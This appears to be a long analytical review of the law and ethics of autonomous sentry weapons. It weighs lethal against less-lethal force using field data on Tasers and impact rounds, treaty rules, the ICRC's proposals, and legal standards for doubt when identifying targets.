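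Wood thinks the conclusion holds even more firmly against insurgents, for two reasons. The first is that insurgents are hard to tell from civilians, so more of the people the robot shoots will be innocent. The second is that a state that regards insurgents as criminals should arrest and try them, which it can do if the robot shoots them in the knee to keep them on the ground until soldiers arrive. The second reason is legally doubtful, because a state in an armed conflict can treat insurgents as criminals and still attack them as fighters, without having to choose as Wood supposes.

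Killing is sometimes the only option, but Wood argues that the robot can then ask a human for permission and remain autonomous in everything else. Anyone who defends a lethal autonomous weapon must therefore show both that killing is sometimes necessary and that the machine has to make that decision alone. Wood puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires it to check whether a new weapon is lawful.

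Wood considers the objection that a robot could use minimum force, wounding in most cases and killing in a few. He admits that this position is easier to defend in theory. But the least harmful means is hard to identify in a fast fight with incomplete information, and weighing harm against military benefit takes moral judgement that he thinks machines lack. A cautious designer would end up with a less-lethal robot anyway. Sparrow (2016) raises similar doubts in *Robots and respect*. Whether force is excessive depends on the aim of the attack, the size of the advantage and the alternatives, and Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer judging these without human-level intelligence. His doubt predates today's AI models, so a reviewer should test whether it still holds.

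Wood also considers drones that fire missiles such as the Hellfire, whose force cannot be reduced. He replies that the drone can ask permission here too, and that small drones with light firearms might be better value, since a Hellfire costs about $117,000 and a rifle round costs cents. He also addresses the objection that soldiers may attack enemy fighters because of their status. He answers that the attack must still serve a military purpose, and that his argument concerns the law on weapons, which is separate from the law on what soldiers may do.

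Wood would let human handlers give blanket permission in advance for whatever force the robot's software selects, so that nobody has to make split-second decisions alongside it. But this would allow the lethal autonomous weapons he set out to exclude, because the robot could kill people while the commander who gave permission was asleep.

### The people behind the robot

Wood's robot mostly puts only itself at risk, but the sentry guards a post with soldiers in it. A man with a bullet in his knee can still fire a rifle, throw a grenade or set off an explosive vest. If he is already within range of the post, wounding him instead of killing him leaves the soldiers in danger. Wood accepts that civilians or friendly troops might die if a robot doesn't kill because it cannot reach a human in time. He still expects far fewer deaths on average than a lethal robot would cause. He gives no figures,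 and a commander responsible for his own soldiers need not accept an average that includes enemy deaths.

Asking a soldier for permission helps only if the soldier has time to decide. The man who would need 43 seconds to walk to the post could run there in ten, at six metres a second. In those ten seconds, the soldier would have to notice the alert, look at a screen and decide.

A disabled fighter may also return to combat, although Wood replies that this is unlikely for an insurgent with a shattered knee and little access to a hospital. Regular armies have surgeons, and some of their wounded do return to duty. But the law already accepts that risk, because it protects a wounded soldier who is hors de combat even if he will be fit again in three months. The chance that he will return is a modest military reason for shooting to kill in the first place.

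The machine also has military value. Wood argues in footnotes that a robot is worth less than a human life, which is hard to dispute as a moral claim. In combat, though, soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters to save a truck or a radar, and a robot has no lower status in law than a truck. Losing a robot sentry also opens a gap in the defences, so part of its value is that it protects the people behind it.

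Wood concedes that necessity would not rule out lethal robots if they fought better than less-lethal ones by enough to justify the added harm. He has no direct reply to someone who believes they would fight that much better, but he can still demand evidence of the advantage.

Wood's own example of restraint is also weak. He counts a robot as non-lethal if it is not programmed to kill, even when it fires a rifle. A rifle bullet in the thigh or belly can easily kill, and police forces generally treat shooting at a person as lethal force wherever the officer aims. His argument works better for weapons designed to incapacitate, provided they work as intended.

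### Death as a superfluous injury

Like Goodman, Wood bases the legal half of his argument on Article 35(2), which bans superfluous injury. Lawyers usually read it as a rule about types of injury. They ask whether an exploding or flattening bullet makes wounds worse than its military purpose requires, not whether a particular person had to die. On that reading, the article would not prohibit a robot that fires ordinary rifle bullets, because it causes the same wounds as a rifle, which no treaty bans.

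Wood can answer that the weapon under review is the whole robot, including the software that controls where it aims. Sparrow also thinks of the robot this way, pointing out that an officer who launches an autonomous aircraft is not launching the missile it carries. On that view, a robot that always shot people in the head would be open to challenge even if its rifle was not. Wood cites a 1997 report for the ICRC that proposed counting a weapon's injuries as superfluous if more than 25 per cent of its victims died in the field.

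Soldiers are trained to fire at the middle of the body, and a robot that does the same makes death no more inevitable than they do. The article therefore probably covers a machine built to guarantee death, but not most lethal robots. A weapons review doesn't support the argument either, because the reviewer has to determine whether any rule forbids the weapon, but the state does not have to prove that a less harmful weapon would have failed.

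The 2020 paper seems to have drawn no published rebuttal, but Wood's later work is more favourable to autonomous weapons. In an article on the military use of AI, he argues that systems which select and engage targets without any human oversight can be permissible. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he defends their use even against uniformed soldiers. This does not strictly contradict his earlier view, since a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians and still kill needlessly. But he now assumes that war often requires armies to neutralise enemy combatants, and he leaves challenges to that assumption for others.

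### The case for lethal weapons under existing law

*Bombs, Bots* also argues in detail that existing law can deal with these weapons. Wood holds that the principle of distinction mainly regulates how people use a weapon, so a machine that would make mistakes in a crowded town may be lawful on an empty battlefield. In a war between uniformed armies, the machine has to recognise a uniform about as well as a soldier would, and he believes machines can already do this. The law protects an enemy who *clearly* expresses an intention to surrender, so the machine doesn't have to infer unexpressed intentions, and software can learn to recognise raised hands or a dropped rifle. Wood cites claims that some South Korean sentry guns can already recognise several signs of surrender and call on people to give up.

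Attackers' legal duty to spare the wounded depends on the information reasonably available to them, so an infantryman clearing a trench is held to a higher standard than a pilot overhead. This helps the defenders of long-range autonomous weapons, but it raises the standard for the patient robot that Arkin has in mind, because that robot could approach a man and see whether he is wounded.

Supporters also argue that precise machines would spare civilians. Arkin suggests that if robots obeyed the law better than soldiers do, there might even be a moral duty to use them. Sparrow objects that the soldiers' record is the wrong standard, because a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow is right about blame, but a commander choosing between weapons has a duty of precaution to choose the means that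 will harm civilians least. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, defend lethal robots without counting lives, using the theory of rights that underlies just war thinking.

Precision is only sometimes a reason to make a robot lethal. If a robot mistakes a shepherd for a gunman, the shepherd is safer if the robot has no gun. A lethal robot protects civilians better when the alternative is a less precise weapon, such as artillery, or when the robot has to stop someone who is about to kill them.

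Several military powers resist new law on autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to block treaty negotiations in 2021, and the United States proposed a code of conduct instead. At the November 2026 conference, around 100 countries supported binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

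Humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, as opponents of a treaty commonly argue, but it leaves states free to choose a less-lethal design or one that targets only objects. A government's opposition to a treaty therefore does not show that its autonomous weapons need to be able to kill people.

### Weapons that engage only objects

The ICRC does not want individual states to decide whether autonomous weapons should be able to kill people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed a ban on developing or using lethal autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents people. A separate clause would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.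 Earlier drafts of the experts' text contained that restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also thinks armies' anti-personnel robots could end up in police work, where the stricter standard applies, and fears that armed groups and criminals will acquire them, as they have other weapons.

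The ICRC uses the example of a civilian bus to explain the restriction to military objectives by nature. The bus is a military objective while it carries soldiers, but it may be back in ordinary service by the time an autonomous weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status in that way.

An autonomous weapon that targets only objects can still kill people, because tanks and warships have crews. However, it does not select people as targets, and a crew can leave the target by abandoning the tank. A soldier on foot cannot do this when a weapon targets people, because its sensor matches the shape of the soldier's own body to a target profile.

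The ICRC's clause applies to *lethal* autonomous weapons. As the experts worded it, that would include a robot with both a gun and a less-lethal weapon, but perhaps not one with only a less-lethal weapon. The British organisation Article 36 argues against limiting the rules to lethal weapons. Brehm's 2019 policy note for the organisation, *Targeting people*, criticises a German army paper that would have prohibited only certain lethal systems and exempted those that use less-lethal force on people.

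Several of Brehm's objections do not depend on whether the weapon kills. Deciding whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities requires judgement in context, and data on a person's clothing, gestures and weapon cannot replace that judgement. She points to American drone strikes on groups of men whose behaviour matched a "signature" of terrorist activity. Critics of those strikes argued that the categories were biased by sex and race, and weakened the protection of civilian men of military age. A human attacker can also spare someone he could lawfully attack, and a commander who fixes the decision in an algorithm beforehand gives up that discretion.

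Brehm is also wary of the usual remedy, clearing people out of the area and controlling who enters. This reduces mistakes but may reverse the burden of proof. When there is doubt, the law presumes that a person is protected, but users of the weapon may come to expect anyone inside the fence, even a lost shepherd, to show that he is not a target.

An objects-only rule would burden the soldiers in the post, because one of them would have to stay awake and make every decision to fire. Many posts already work that way, and a robot 60 metres out would give the soldiers earlier warning. The rule would still let them mount a remote-controlled gun on the robot, because a person would choose the target. They would lose the speed of an autonomous weapon, which would matter if several men ran at them at once or the enemy jammed the link.

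States have not accepted the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC repeated its call for the ban after the November conference and, as Anews reports, cited the support of 163 states for a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Those states supported negotiating an instrument, but not necessarily one that includes the ban. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants such a ban.

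### Respect for the person in front of the machine

Many people would object to a robot killing anyone, even if it never mistook a civilian for a soldier, and Sparrow tries to explain why. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that whatever we deliberately do to someone must be directed at him as a person. He should be able to recognise that the act expresses an attitude towards him and is not just a reaction to the situation. Soldiers can meet this standard even when they kill, by acknowledging what makes the enemy a combatant. When a robot selects the target, in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

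Sparrow sees a difficulty with this. A robot is not a moral agent, so it may make more sense to regard it as a tool an officer uses to kill. The officer does not know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates, and the ethics of war has not ruled that out. Sparrow therefore relies instead on convention. What counts as respect depends partly on shared understandings. Mutilating a corpse, for example, is a war crime even though it causes the dead no suffering. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to allowing robots to kill. In his view, people feel that such a robot treats human beings like vermin.

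*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply in the same journal, rejects any moral distinction between autonomous weapons and the weapons that armies already use. It also argues that using a robot is consistent with respect if soldiers would be morally permitted to do the same job but would kill more civilians than the robot would.

Public opinion is also weak support for Sparrow's argument. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) cites polling by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who found Americans much more willing to use autonomous weapons that would protect US forces, which is the sentry's job. If convention determines what respect requires, a change in convention could make the robot acceptable.

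Sparrow writes about killing, but Nagel's principle covers anything one person intentionally does to another. Read strictly, it means that a man stunned or knocked down by a machine has the same complaint as a man shot by one, because nobody considered him as a person before he was hit. The argument from convention is harder to extend to incapacitation, because Sparrow's survey was about killing and people tolerate electric fences, which hurt whoever touches them without anyone deciding at the time to hurt that person.

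A man who recovers after an attack with a less-lethal weapon can ask who did this to him and why, and the army can explain itself, apologise or pay him compensation. He then gets, belatedly, some of the acknowledgement that Nagel's principle requires. But less-lethal weapons sometimes kill, so not everyone attacked with one will live to receive it.

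## What incapacitating weapons can do

To stop a person without killing them, a robot needs an incapacitating weapon. Police forces have used such weapons far more than armies have, so most of the evidence about them comes from arrests and protests. In an arrest, officers usually fire from a few metres away, with colleagues nearby to handcuff the person.

Armies and manufacturers often call these weapons "non-lethal". Coleman (2015), in *Possible Ethical Problems with Military Use of Non-Lethal Weapons*, considers the term problematic because almost any weapon can kill in some situations. He uses it only for weapons whose intended effects are temporary, fairly minor and reversible. That would exclude weapons meant to maim, including the rifle bullet in the knee that Wood proposes.

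### The main kinds

| Weapon | Effect | Rough range | How long it lasts | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact projectile (foam, rubber or plastic) | A painful blow | Up to 30 or 40 metres | Seconds to minutes | Body armour, thick clothing, a miss |
| Electric darts | Muscles contract involuntarily | Up to about 14 metres | Usually 5 seconds, renewable | One dart misses or catches in clothing |
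| Loud sound | Warning, then discomfort | Hundreds of metres for a voice, much less for pain | While it is on | Deafness, ear protection |
| Dazzling light | Glare | Tens to hundreds of metres | While it is on, and briefly afterwards | He looks away or wears filters |
| Heat beam | Burning sensation on the skin | Several hundred metres | While he is in the beam | He has cover or cannot move away |
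| Net or tether | Binds arms or legs | A few metres | Until someone cuts it or he gets free | A miss, a fast-moving target |
| Chemical irritant | Pain in the eyes, skin and airways | A few metres for a spray, more for a launcher | Minutes or longer | Wind, a gas mask, low sensitivity |

Only electric shock and nets can physically stop a man who is determined to keep going. The other weapons hurt or disorient him, and they work only if he responds by stopping or turning back, which some people don't do. *When Tasers Fail* (Gilbert, Caputo and Hing, 2019), an investigation for the broadcaster American Public Media, describes a 2016 standoff in Burlington, Vermont. Phil Grenon, a mentally ill 76-year-old, was hiding in his shower with a knife in each hand. An officer fired eight capsules of pepper-like irritant at the wall above him. Grenon coughed once, while the officers in the room had coughing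 fits. A Taser, the electric weapon that most American patrol officers carry, had already failed at his front door, and it failed again that night before the police shot him dead.

Enemy soldiers are likely to be harder to incapacitate than the people police deal with. Body armour absorbs foam rounds and stops darts from reaching the skin, and many soldiers carry gas masks and ear protection. These weapons are therefore less effective against an equipped fighter than against a lightly dressed civilian, whom the robot may have no right to attack.

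The heat beam has the longest reach of the weapons that cause pain. Coleman describes the American version, the Active Denial System, as a beam about two metres across that makes people want to flee at once. The pain stops almost as soon as they leave the beam. This may be enough if the soldiers in the post only want the approaching man to go away. But a wounded man may be unable to get out of the beam, and a robot that treated his failure to move as defiance would keep burning him. The US military sent the system to Afghanistan in 2010 and withdrew it without using it.

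### How often they stop a person

The best field data are on Tasers, which fire two barbed darts on thin wires. Gilbert and colleagues explain that, for the weapon to work, both darts must hit and each must end up within an inch or so of the skin. They must also land at least a foot apart, because otherwise the current passes through too little muscle. A heavy coat can stop the weapon from working, and a convulsing person may pull out a dart or break a wire.

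Gilbert and colleagues asked the police departments of the 20 largest American cities for their records of Taser use and received usable data from 12, covering more than 30,000 uses. The share of uses that officers rated effective ranged from 54.7 per cent in Indianapolis to 79.5 per cent in El Paso. In 2015 the head of the manufacturer, Axon, had claimed 80 to 95 per cent.

The departments count uses differently, so their success rates cannot be compared directly. Suppose an officer fires three times and only the third shock works. Los Angeles, which counts trigger pulls, records a success rate of 33 per cent, while New York, which counts each officer's Taser once, records 100 per cent. A reviewer who reads that a weapon "works 80 per cent of the time" should ask what counts as one use, since the first shot matters most when a sentry faces a running man.

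Axon objects that most of these figures leave out people who give in when they see the weapon. Northamptonshire Police's *Taser Framework* (2025) lists 764 Taser incidents in twelve months but only 54 firings. In many of the others, officers drew the weapon or put its red aiming dot on someone. A robot could also use a red dot, but the person would have to notice it, understand it and believe that obeying would keep them safe. If the threat fails, the relevant figure is how often the shot works on people who did not give in to the threat.

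Safety and effectiveness can conflict. From 2009 Axon introduced models with roughly half the electrical charge of its X26, which it said would be safer for suspects. New York, Los Angeles and Houston all switched to them. WCBE (2019), a radio station that carried the investigation's results, reports that effectiveness then fell by a statistically significant 6 to 7 percentage points in each city. Gilbert and colleagues do not claim to know why. Axon had also changed the angle at which the darts leave the weapon in Houston's model, so officers had to stand further back for it to work reliably.

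Impact projectiles did worse in Los Angeles, where police use a 40-millimetre launcher that fires hard-foam rounds at more than 200 miles an hour. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), about 37 per cent of the rounds fired in 2023 led to officers subduing the person. The rate for the previous three years was roughly 45 per cent, but the department counted differently then. The 2023 figure is a share of rounds, so it understates how often an officer who fires several rounds eventually succeeds.

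Guns also fail. LAPD's *2024 Use of Force Year-End Review* records 29 shootings by Los Angeles officers, who fired an average of 10.4 rounds per incident and hit nobody in seven incidents. A reviewer should therefore compare an incapacitating weapon with a gun's real performance, testing both from the same robot at the same distances. A gun still has a longer range and can keep firing.

A failed attempt can also be fatal. Gilbert and colleagues found 258 fatal police shootings in the United States from 2015 to 2017 that followed a Taser failure. In 106 of them, the person became more violent after the shock. The shock may have provoked them, although some were probably becoming more violent anyway. Judging by these figures, a less-lethal weapon is usually less reliable than a gun against an identified fighter who is about to fire or throw a grenade, so even the ICRC's rule would not require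 the robot to try it first. The robot can risk a failed attempt when an unidentified man is still some distance away.

### Injuries and deaths

*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the medical literature since 1990 on injuries from rubber bullets, plastic bullets, bean bags and similar rounds. The review included 26 of the 3,228 articles screened. These covered 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 suffered permanent disability.

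The 3 per cent death rate does not apply to everyone who is hit, because the studies mostly covered people with recorded injuries and nobody knows how many others went home with a bruise. The review also classed 71 per cent of the survivors' injuries as severe, but its definition of severe included any injury that needed professional care, such as a cut that needed stitches. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to combine them in a meta-analysis.

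Haar and colleagues found that 261 of 310 eye injuries from impact rounds caused permanent blindness, whereas only 7 of 738 limb injuries caused permanent disability. About half the deaths came from hits to the head or neck. Accuracy therefore largely determines how dangerous a round is. Manufacturers give many of these rounds a broad surface so that they lose speed quickly and are less likely to penetrate the skin, but this also makes their flight unpredictable. They can kill at close range, and at long range they may hit the wrong person or the wrong part of the body. A robot could measure the distance better than an officer can, but the round's flight would still be unpredictable.

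The type of round matters just as much. Physicians for Human Rights' *Lethal in Disguise 2*, a later report from the same campaign as Haar's review, found 2,190 people with projectile injuries in literature published from 2016 to 2021. Only twelve had died, but 945 had permanent disabilities, a far higher share than in the earlier review. Metal birdshot, a hunting load that some police forces fire at crowds, caused 82 per cent of the injuries. A reviewer can therefore learn very little about the round on a particular robot from a single figure for "rubber bullets".

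Electric weapons have a milder record. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 studies of real police encounters. The average injury rate, weighted by the number of incidents, was 24.5 per cent for electric weapons and 59.4 per cent for officers using their hands and bodies. In the better studies these rates were much closer, at 26.8 and 31.4 per cent, and the rate for pepper spray was only 6 per cent. But the rates for electric weapons ranged from 0 to 75.6 per cent, partly because the studies defined injury differently, and at least two did not count puncture wounds from the darts.

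Some people die after a Taser shock, often because of a fall or an existing illness. Coleman mentions a man in New York who fell head first more than three metres onto a pavement. Much of the laboratory evidence that Tasers are safe comes from studies that Axon paid for. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure*, a systematic review, rated 22 studies as having a higher risk of bias, and Axon funded 13 of them.

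### How the US military measures the risk

US Department of Defense policy requires non-lethal weapons to be designed to incapacitate people while keeping deaths and permanent injuries to a minimum. It does not require them to have no chance of killing. The department measures the danger as the *risk of significant injury*, the probability that the weapon will kill someone, injure them permanently or, roughly speaking, leave them needing more than basic first aid.

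For a projectile, analysts first measure how hard it strikes at a given distance. They then estimate how often it will hit each part of the body, and how likely a blow of that force is to cause a significant injury there. In simplified form:

Risk = the sum, over all parts of the body, of (chance of hitting that part) × (chance of significant injury if it does)

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of rounds hit the head and half of those cause a significant injury, while 98 per cent hit elsewhere and 1 per cent of those do. The risk of significant injury per round is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2 per cent. If people duck when they see the robot and 6 per cent of rounds now hit the head, the risk rises to about 4 per cent, even though the weapon is the same.

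Researchers estimate the chance of injury to each part of the body using cadavers, animals, computer models and artificial targets, because it would be unethical to injure volunteers. *Verification and optimization of impact-response consistency in human thoracic targets* (2026) covers artificial chests for such tests, and cites poorly understood injury mechanisms as one reason that these weapons still cause serious harm. Researchers can also test for the wrong injury. Fierz (2024), in *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, reports that the original energy limits for crowd-control rounds were meant to prevent them from penetrating the eye. A round that doesn't penetrate the eye can still blind it permanently, and she found 36 known cases of eye injury from Swiss rubber pellets since 1980.

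Coleman adds that test volunteers are healthy, and that testers put down mats or catch them when they fall. Researchers have tried the heat beam on hundreds of people, but legal rules kept them from testing it on children or on people with various illnesses. A lost civilian on a dark road may belong to one of those groups. The measure also doesn't cover whether the weapon works, so a reviewer needs a separate figure for effectiveness.

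### What the law forbids in war

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars states from using riot control agents, such as tear gas and pepper spray, "as a method of warfare", but allows them for law enforcement, including domestic riot control. A sentry robot in an occupied town could therefore use tear gas for police work but not to repel an enemy attack. Coleman thinks states could perhaps argue that the convention also allows tear gas in operations other than war. The United States reads the ban narrowly, and a 1975 executive order lets its forces use riot control agents in some defensive situations, such as when attackers hide behind civilians.

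The ban seems perverse because it forbids soldiers to gas a man they may shoot. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, complained of this to Congress in 2003. Coleman attributes the ban to the fear that armies would use gas to drive people out of cover and then shoot them. An army under gas attack also can't tell at first whether the gas is deadly, and may retaliate with something worse.

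Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1995, bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Lasers that only dazzle remain lawful, but states must take all feasible precautions to avoid blinding anyone. A beam that dazzles at 200 metres may damage an eye at 10, so a robot with a dazzling laser would have to measure the distance and reduce the power as a person approached, or switch the laser off. Some soldiers might prefer blindness to death, but Coleman points out that in a poor country a blind person without family support may end up begging to survive.

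No treaty bans electric shock, nets, foam rounds or heat beams by name, but the general rules still apply, including the rule of distinction. The philosopher Michael Gross has argued that soldiers may sometimes deliberately use less-lethal weapons on civilians if this causes much less harm than explosives would. Coleman objects that this reverses the order the law requires, because soldiers would use force first and find out afterwards whom they had hit. A robot could easily do the same by stunning everyone who approached and leaving soldiers to work out who was a combatant. Giving a spoken warning or shining a lamp at someone is not an attack, but knocking them down with an electric shock probably is.

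### Why soldiers may use them too often

People are more likely to use a weapon that seems harmless. Coleman lists cases in which American police used Tasers when nobody was in serious danger, including on a 72-year-old woman who argued after a traffic stop and a 12-year-old girl who ran away from an officer. Police forces introduce these weapons as an alternative to guns, then write policies that allow them in many more situations. Once officers have a safer way to deal with someone, they accept less risk. Reviews of misuse found that inexperienced or poorly trained officers were more likely to use the weapons wrongly or too early. Coleman expects soldiers to do worse because they receive little training for police work.

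He concedes that clear statistics are lacking, and examples cannot show how common the problem is. In Los Angeles, officers used Tasers, foam launchers and beanbag shotguns 16 per cent more in 2024 than in 2023 in cases below the most serious category, while their use of holds, strikes and other bodily force fell by 11 per cent. Shootings fell from 34 to 29. These figures are consistent with officers using the weapons in place of their hands, their guns or both, though a drop of five shootings in one year may be chance. LAPD's *Use of Force Directive Electronic Control Device Taser 7* (2025) tells officers not to use such weapons on people who seem unarmed and are "merely failing to comply with commands", so a robot set to shock anyone who ignored an order to stop would break that rule.

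Distrust of the weapon can cause the opposite error. In 2015 Los Angeles officers pulled their Taser triggers 1,101 times, with a success rate of 53 per cent. Sid Heal, a retired sheriff's commander, warned in the Los Angeles Times (2016) that officers who expected a failure might reach for their guns sooner. Commanders who set up a robot could make either mistake, and the robot would repeat it whenever it operated.

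The number of people a weapon hurts depends on how often it fires and on the risk each time. If the risk of significant injury is 2 per cent, a robot that fires on ten people will probably cause no significant injuries, but one whose settings let it fire on a thousand will cause about twenty. Blanchard (2023), in *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict*, argues that the debate on autonomous weapons treats death as the standard harm and neglects others, such as the loss of freedom under a power that can use force at will. People who walk past a stun robot every day may suffer that loss even if the robot never fires.

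### When incapacitation makes killing easier

On 23 October 2002, between 40 and 50 armed Chechens seized a Moscow theatre with some 850 to 900 people inside. They demanded that Russian forces leave Chechnya and threatened to kill the hostages. Early on 26 October, Russian special forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into the building. It knocked out many hostages and some of the Chechens, but other Chechens fired back for more than an hour. By Coleman's account, the troops who then entered apparently executed the unconscious Chechens. At least 33 hostage-takers and 129 hostages died. The gas killed almost all of those hostages, and doctors did not know what they were treating.

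The authorities never identified the gas. British government chemists later found traces of carfentanil and remifentanil, two powerful opioids, in samples from survivors. A dose large enough to make everyone in a room unconscious will stop some of them breathing, especially the weak and those lying in a bad position.

Coleman believes that the gas failed the test of distinction, because it struck everyone in the theatre. A conventional assault would have aimed only at the Chechens, though he accepts that it would probably have killed many hostages too. In *Finogenov v Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue and medical care poorly, but it did not find the decision to use gas unlawful in itself. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided by vote that the law enforcement exception does not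 cover spraying such drugs as an aerosol.

The siege bears out both fears about incapacitating weapons, since the gas killed hostages it was supposed to save and made their captors easy to kill. In war, an unconscious man is hors de combat and may not be attacked. A robot with both incapacitating and lethal weapons could stun a man and then, seconds later, shoot him because he was still holding a rifle. Tests of such a robot should include that case.

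### Systems with less-lethal weapons

In September 2022 Israeli media reported that the army had installed a turret over a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. The turret, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helped it lock on to a target and follow it, but a soldier operated it remotely and decided whether to fire, so by these accounts it was not an autonomous weapon. But because its software already did part of the aiming, making it autonomous would have required fewer changes than converting an ordinary gun.

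South Korea's SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s for the border with the North, was closer to the sentry in front of the post. Published descriptions list cameras, a loudspeaker, a machine gun and the option of rubber bullets. It could ask an intruder for a password and raise an alarm if he failed to give it. Some accounts describe a mode in which it could fire by itself, but in 2010 the company said that it could only detect people automatically and that a human had to decide to shoot. A reviewer would have to inspect the system to settle that. The demilitarised zone was also an unusually easy setting for it, because almost nobody has a reason to walk there.

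Physicians for Human Rights considers armed drones the most worrying recent development in crowd control. It knew of only Israeli forces using drones to fire crowd-control weapons, though many other countries had bought the technology. The Israeli drones were remotely operated. Axon announced a remotely operated Taser drone in 2022 and suspended the project within days, after most of its ethics board resigned. There is no public record in these cases of a machine choosing by itself between less-lethal and lethal force.

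### Nobody there to make the arrest

A Taser's shock usually lasts five seconds, which gives police officers a little time to disarm and handcuff someone. When a robot fires the Taser, a soldier has to notice the alert, leave cover and then run for about ten seconds from the post to reach it. By then, the man who was shocked may be on his feet again with whatever he was carrying.

The robot could keep the current on. In *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure*, Kunz, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested shocks of 20 to 30 seconds because a drone may hit someone long before officers arrive. They tried Axon's newest model on 14 volunteers from an Axon training course and found no electrical burns. But they placed the darts by hand on bare skin and studied only the wounds, so their results are little guide to what happens when a man falls on stones in the dark, or to what a long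 shock does to a weak heart. Seven of the volunteers ended the shock before the 30-second limit, which a man shocked by the robot could not do.

If no soldiers come, the robot must let him recover or shock him repeatedly. Repeated shocks soon become a way of holding a prisoner by pain, and Coleman worries that weapons which leave few traces suit torturers. The man may also need medical care. Seven of the studies that Haar and colleagues reviewed noted that delayed treatment made injuries worse. Parties to a conflict must take all possible measures to collect and care for the wounded.

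If a post cannot spare anyone at night, a weapon that drives an intruder away may be more useful than one that immobilizes him. But the intruder can then come back with others, and the soldiers will not have learned who he was.

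## Judging whether a person is a threat

Whether the robot should drive the man off, stun him or shoot him depends on who he is and what he is about to do. Its software has only sensor data, such as a warm shape on a thermal camera, a speed and direction from radar, and perhaps a strong reflection at the end of one arm. From this it has to estimate whether he is a fighter or a civilian, whether he means to attack, whether he is surrendering, and whether he is too badly wounded to defend himself.

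### Status, intent and wounds

In a war between regular armies, a uniform is good evidence of status. It helps much less where fighters dress like everyone else and civilians carry rifles for their own protection. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* accepts that in such places neither machines nor soldiers can usually tell fighters from civilians while nobody is fighting. It proposes holding fire until a person does something hostile, such as aiming a weapon at friendly troops, which software can learn to detect. Other ways of taking part are harder to see. Someone who corrects mortar fire over a mobile phone may have lost his protection from attack, but on camera he looks like any man with a phone. A robot that waits for a visible hostile act will not fire on him, which leaves the soldiers under mortar fire at greater risk.

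Two people can make the same movements with different intentions. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them for personal gain, he remains protected, but if he is taking them to help the enemy, soldiers may attack him while he does it. A person's legal status may also not match his intent. An army cook is a lawful target even if he intends no harm, and a frightened farmer with a shotgun may be about to shoot although he belongs to no army. A single "threat score" would not separate status from intent, so a reviewer should ask which one the software estimates.

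The ICRC points out that a wounded soldier in unbearable pain may gesture incoherently or head for the enemy's lines to get medical care. A man crawling towards a military post may be bleeding, or he may be keeping out of the line of fire. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who *should be recognised* as hors de combat in the circumstances, whatever the attacker believed. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a combat system must therefore either recognise incapacity or operate under limits that stop it from attacking unless the enemy is clearly still able to fight.

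### How much doubt is too much

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The article does not specify how much doubt is needed for this rule to apply. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) collects the widely differing standards that states and the ICRC have set for attackers.

| Source | How sure the attacker must be |
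|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Even slight doubt obliges him to seek more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is a military objective |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, not "mere speculation" |

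Many lawyers reject the ICRC commentary's standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Britain went further, declaring when it ratified Additional Protocol I that the presumption of civilian status does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. This matters a good deal for autonomous sentry weapons that guard soldiers.

The first edition of the U.S. Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, published in 2015, held that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision reversed this, and American commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the information available at the time indicates that he is a military objective. The manual still sets no numerical threshold for certainty, and "indicates" is an undemanding standard. But if the software cannot classify someone at all, the presumption rules out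 an attack. Sari notes that, under the manual, being a male of military age is also not enough by itself to overcome the presumption.

Sari thinks the certainty that the law requires varies with the military advantage at stake and the danger of misidentifying the target, so it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold. An officer can work with a standard that varies, but a robot's software compares its confidence with a preset number that stays the same until somebody changes it.

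Article 50(1) covers only doubt about whether a person is a civilian. If the robot's software has correctly identified an enemy soldier but it is unclear whether he is surrendering, the test under Article 41 is whether an attacker should have recognised the surrender.

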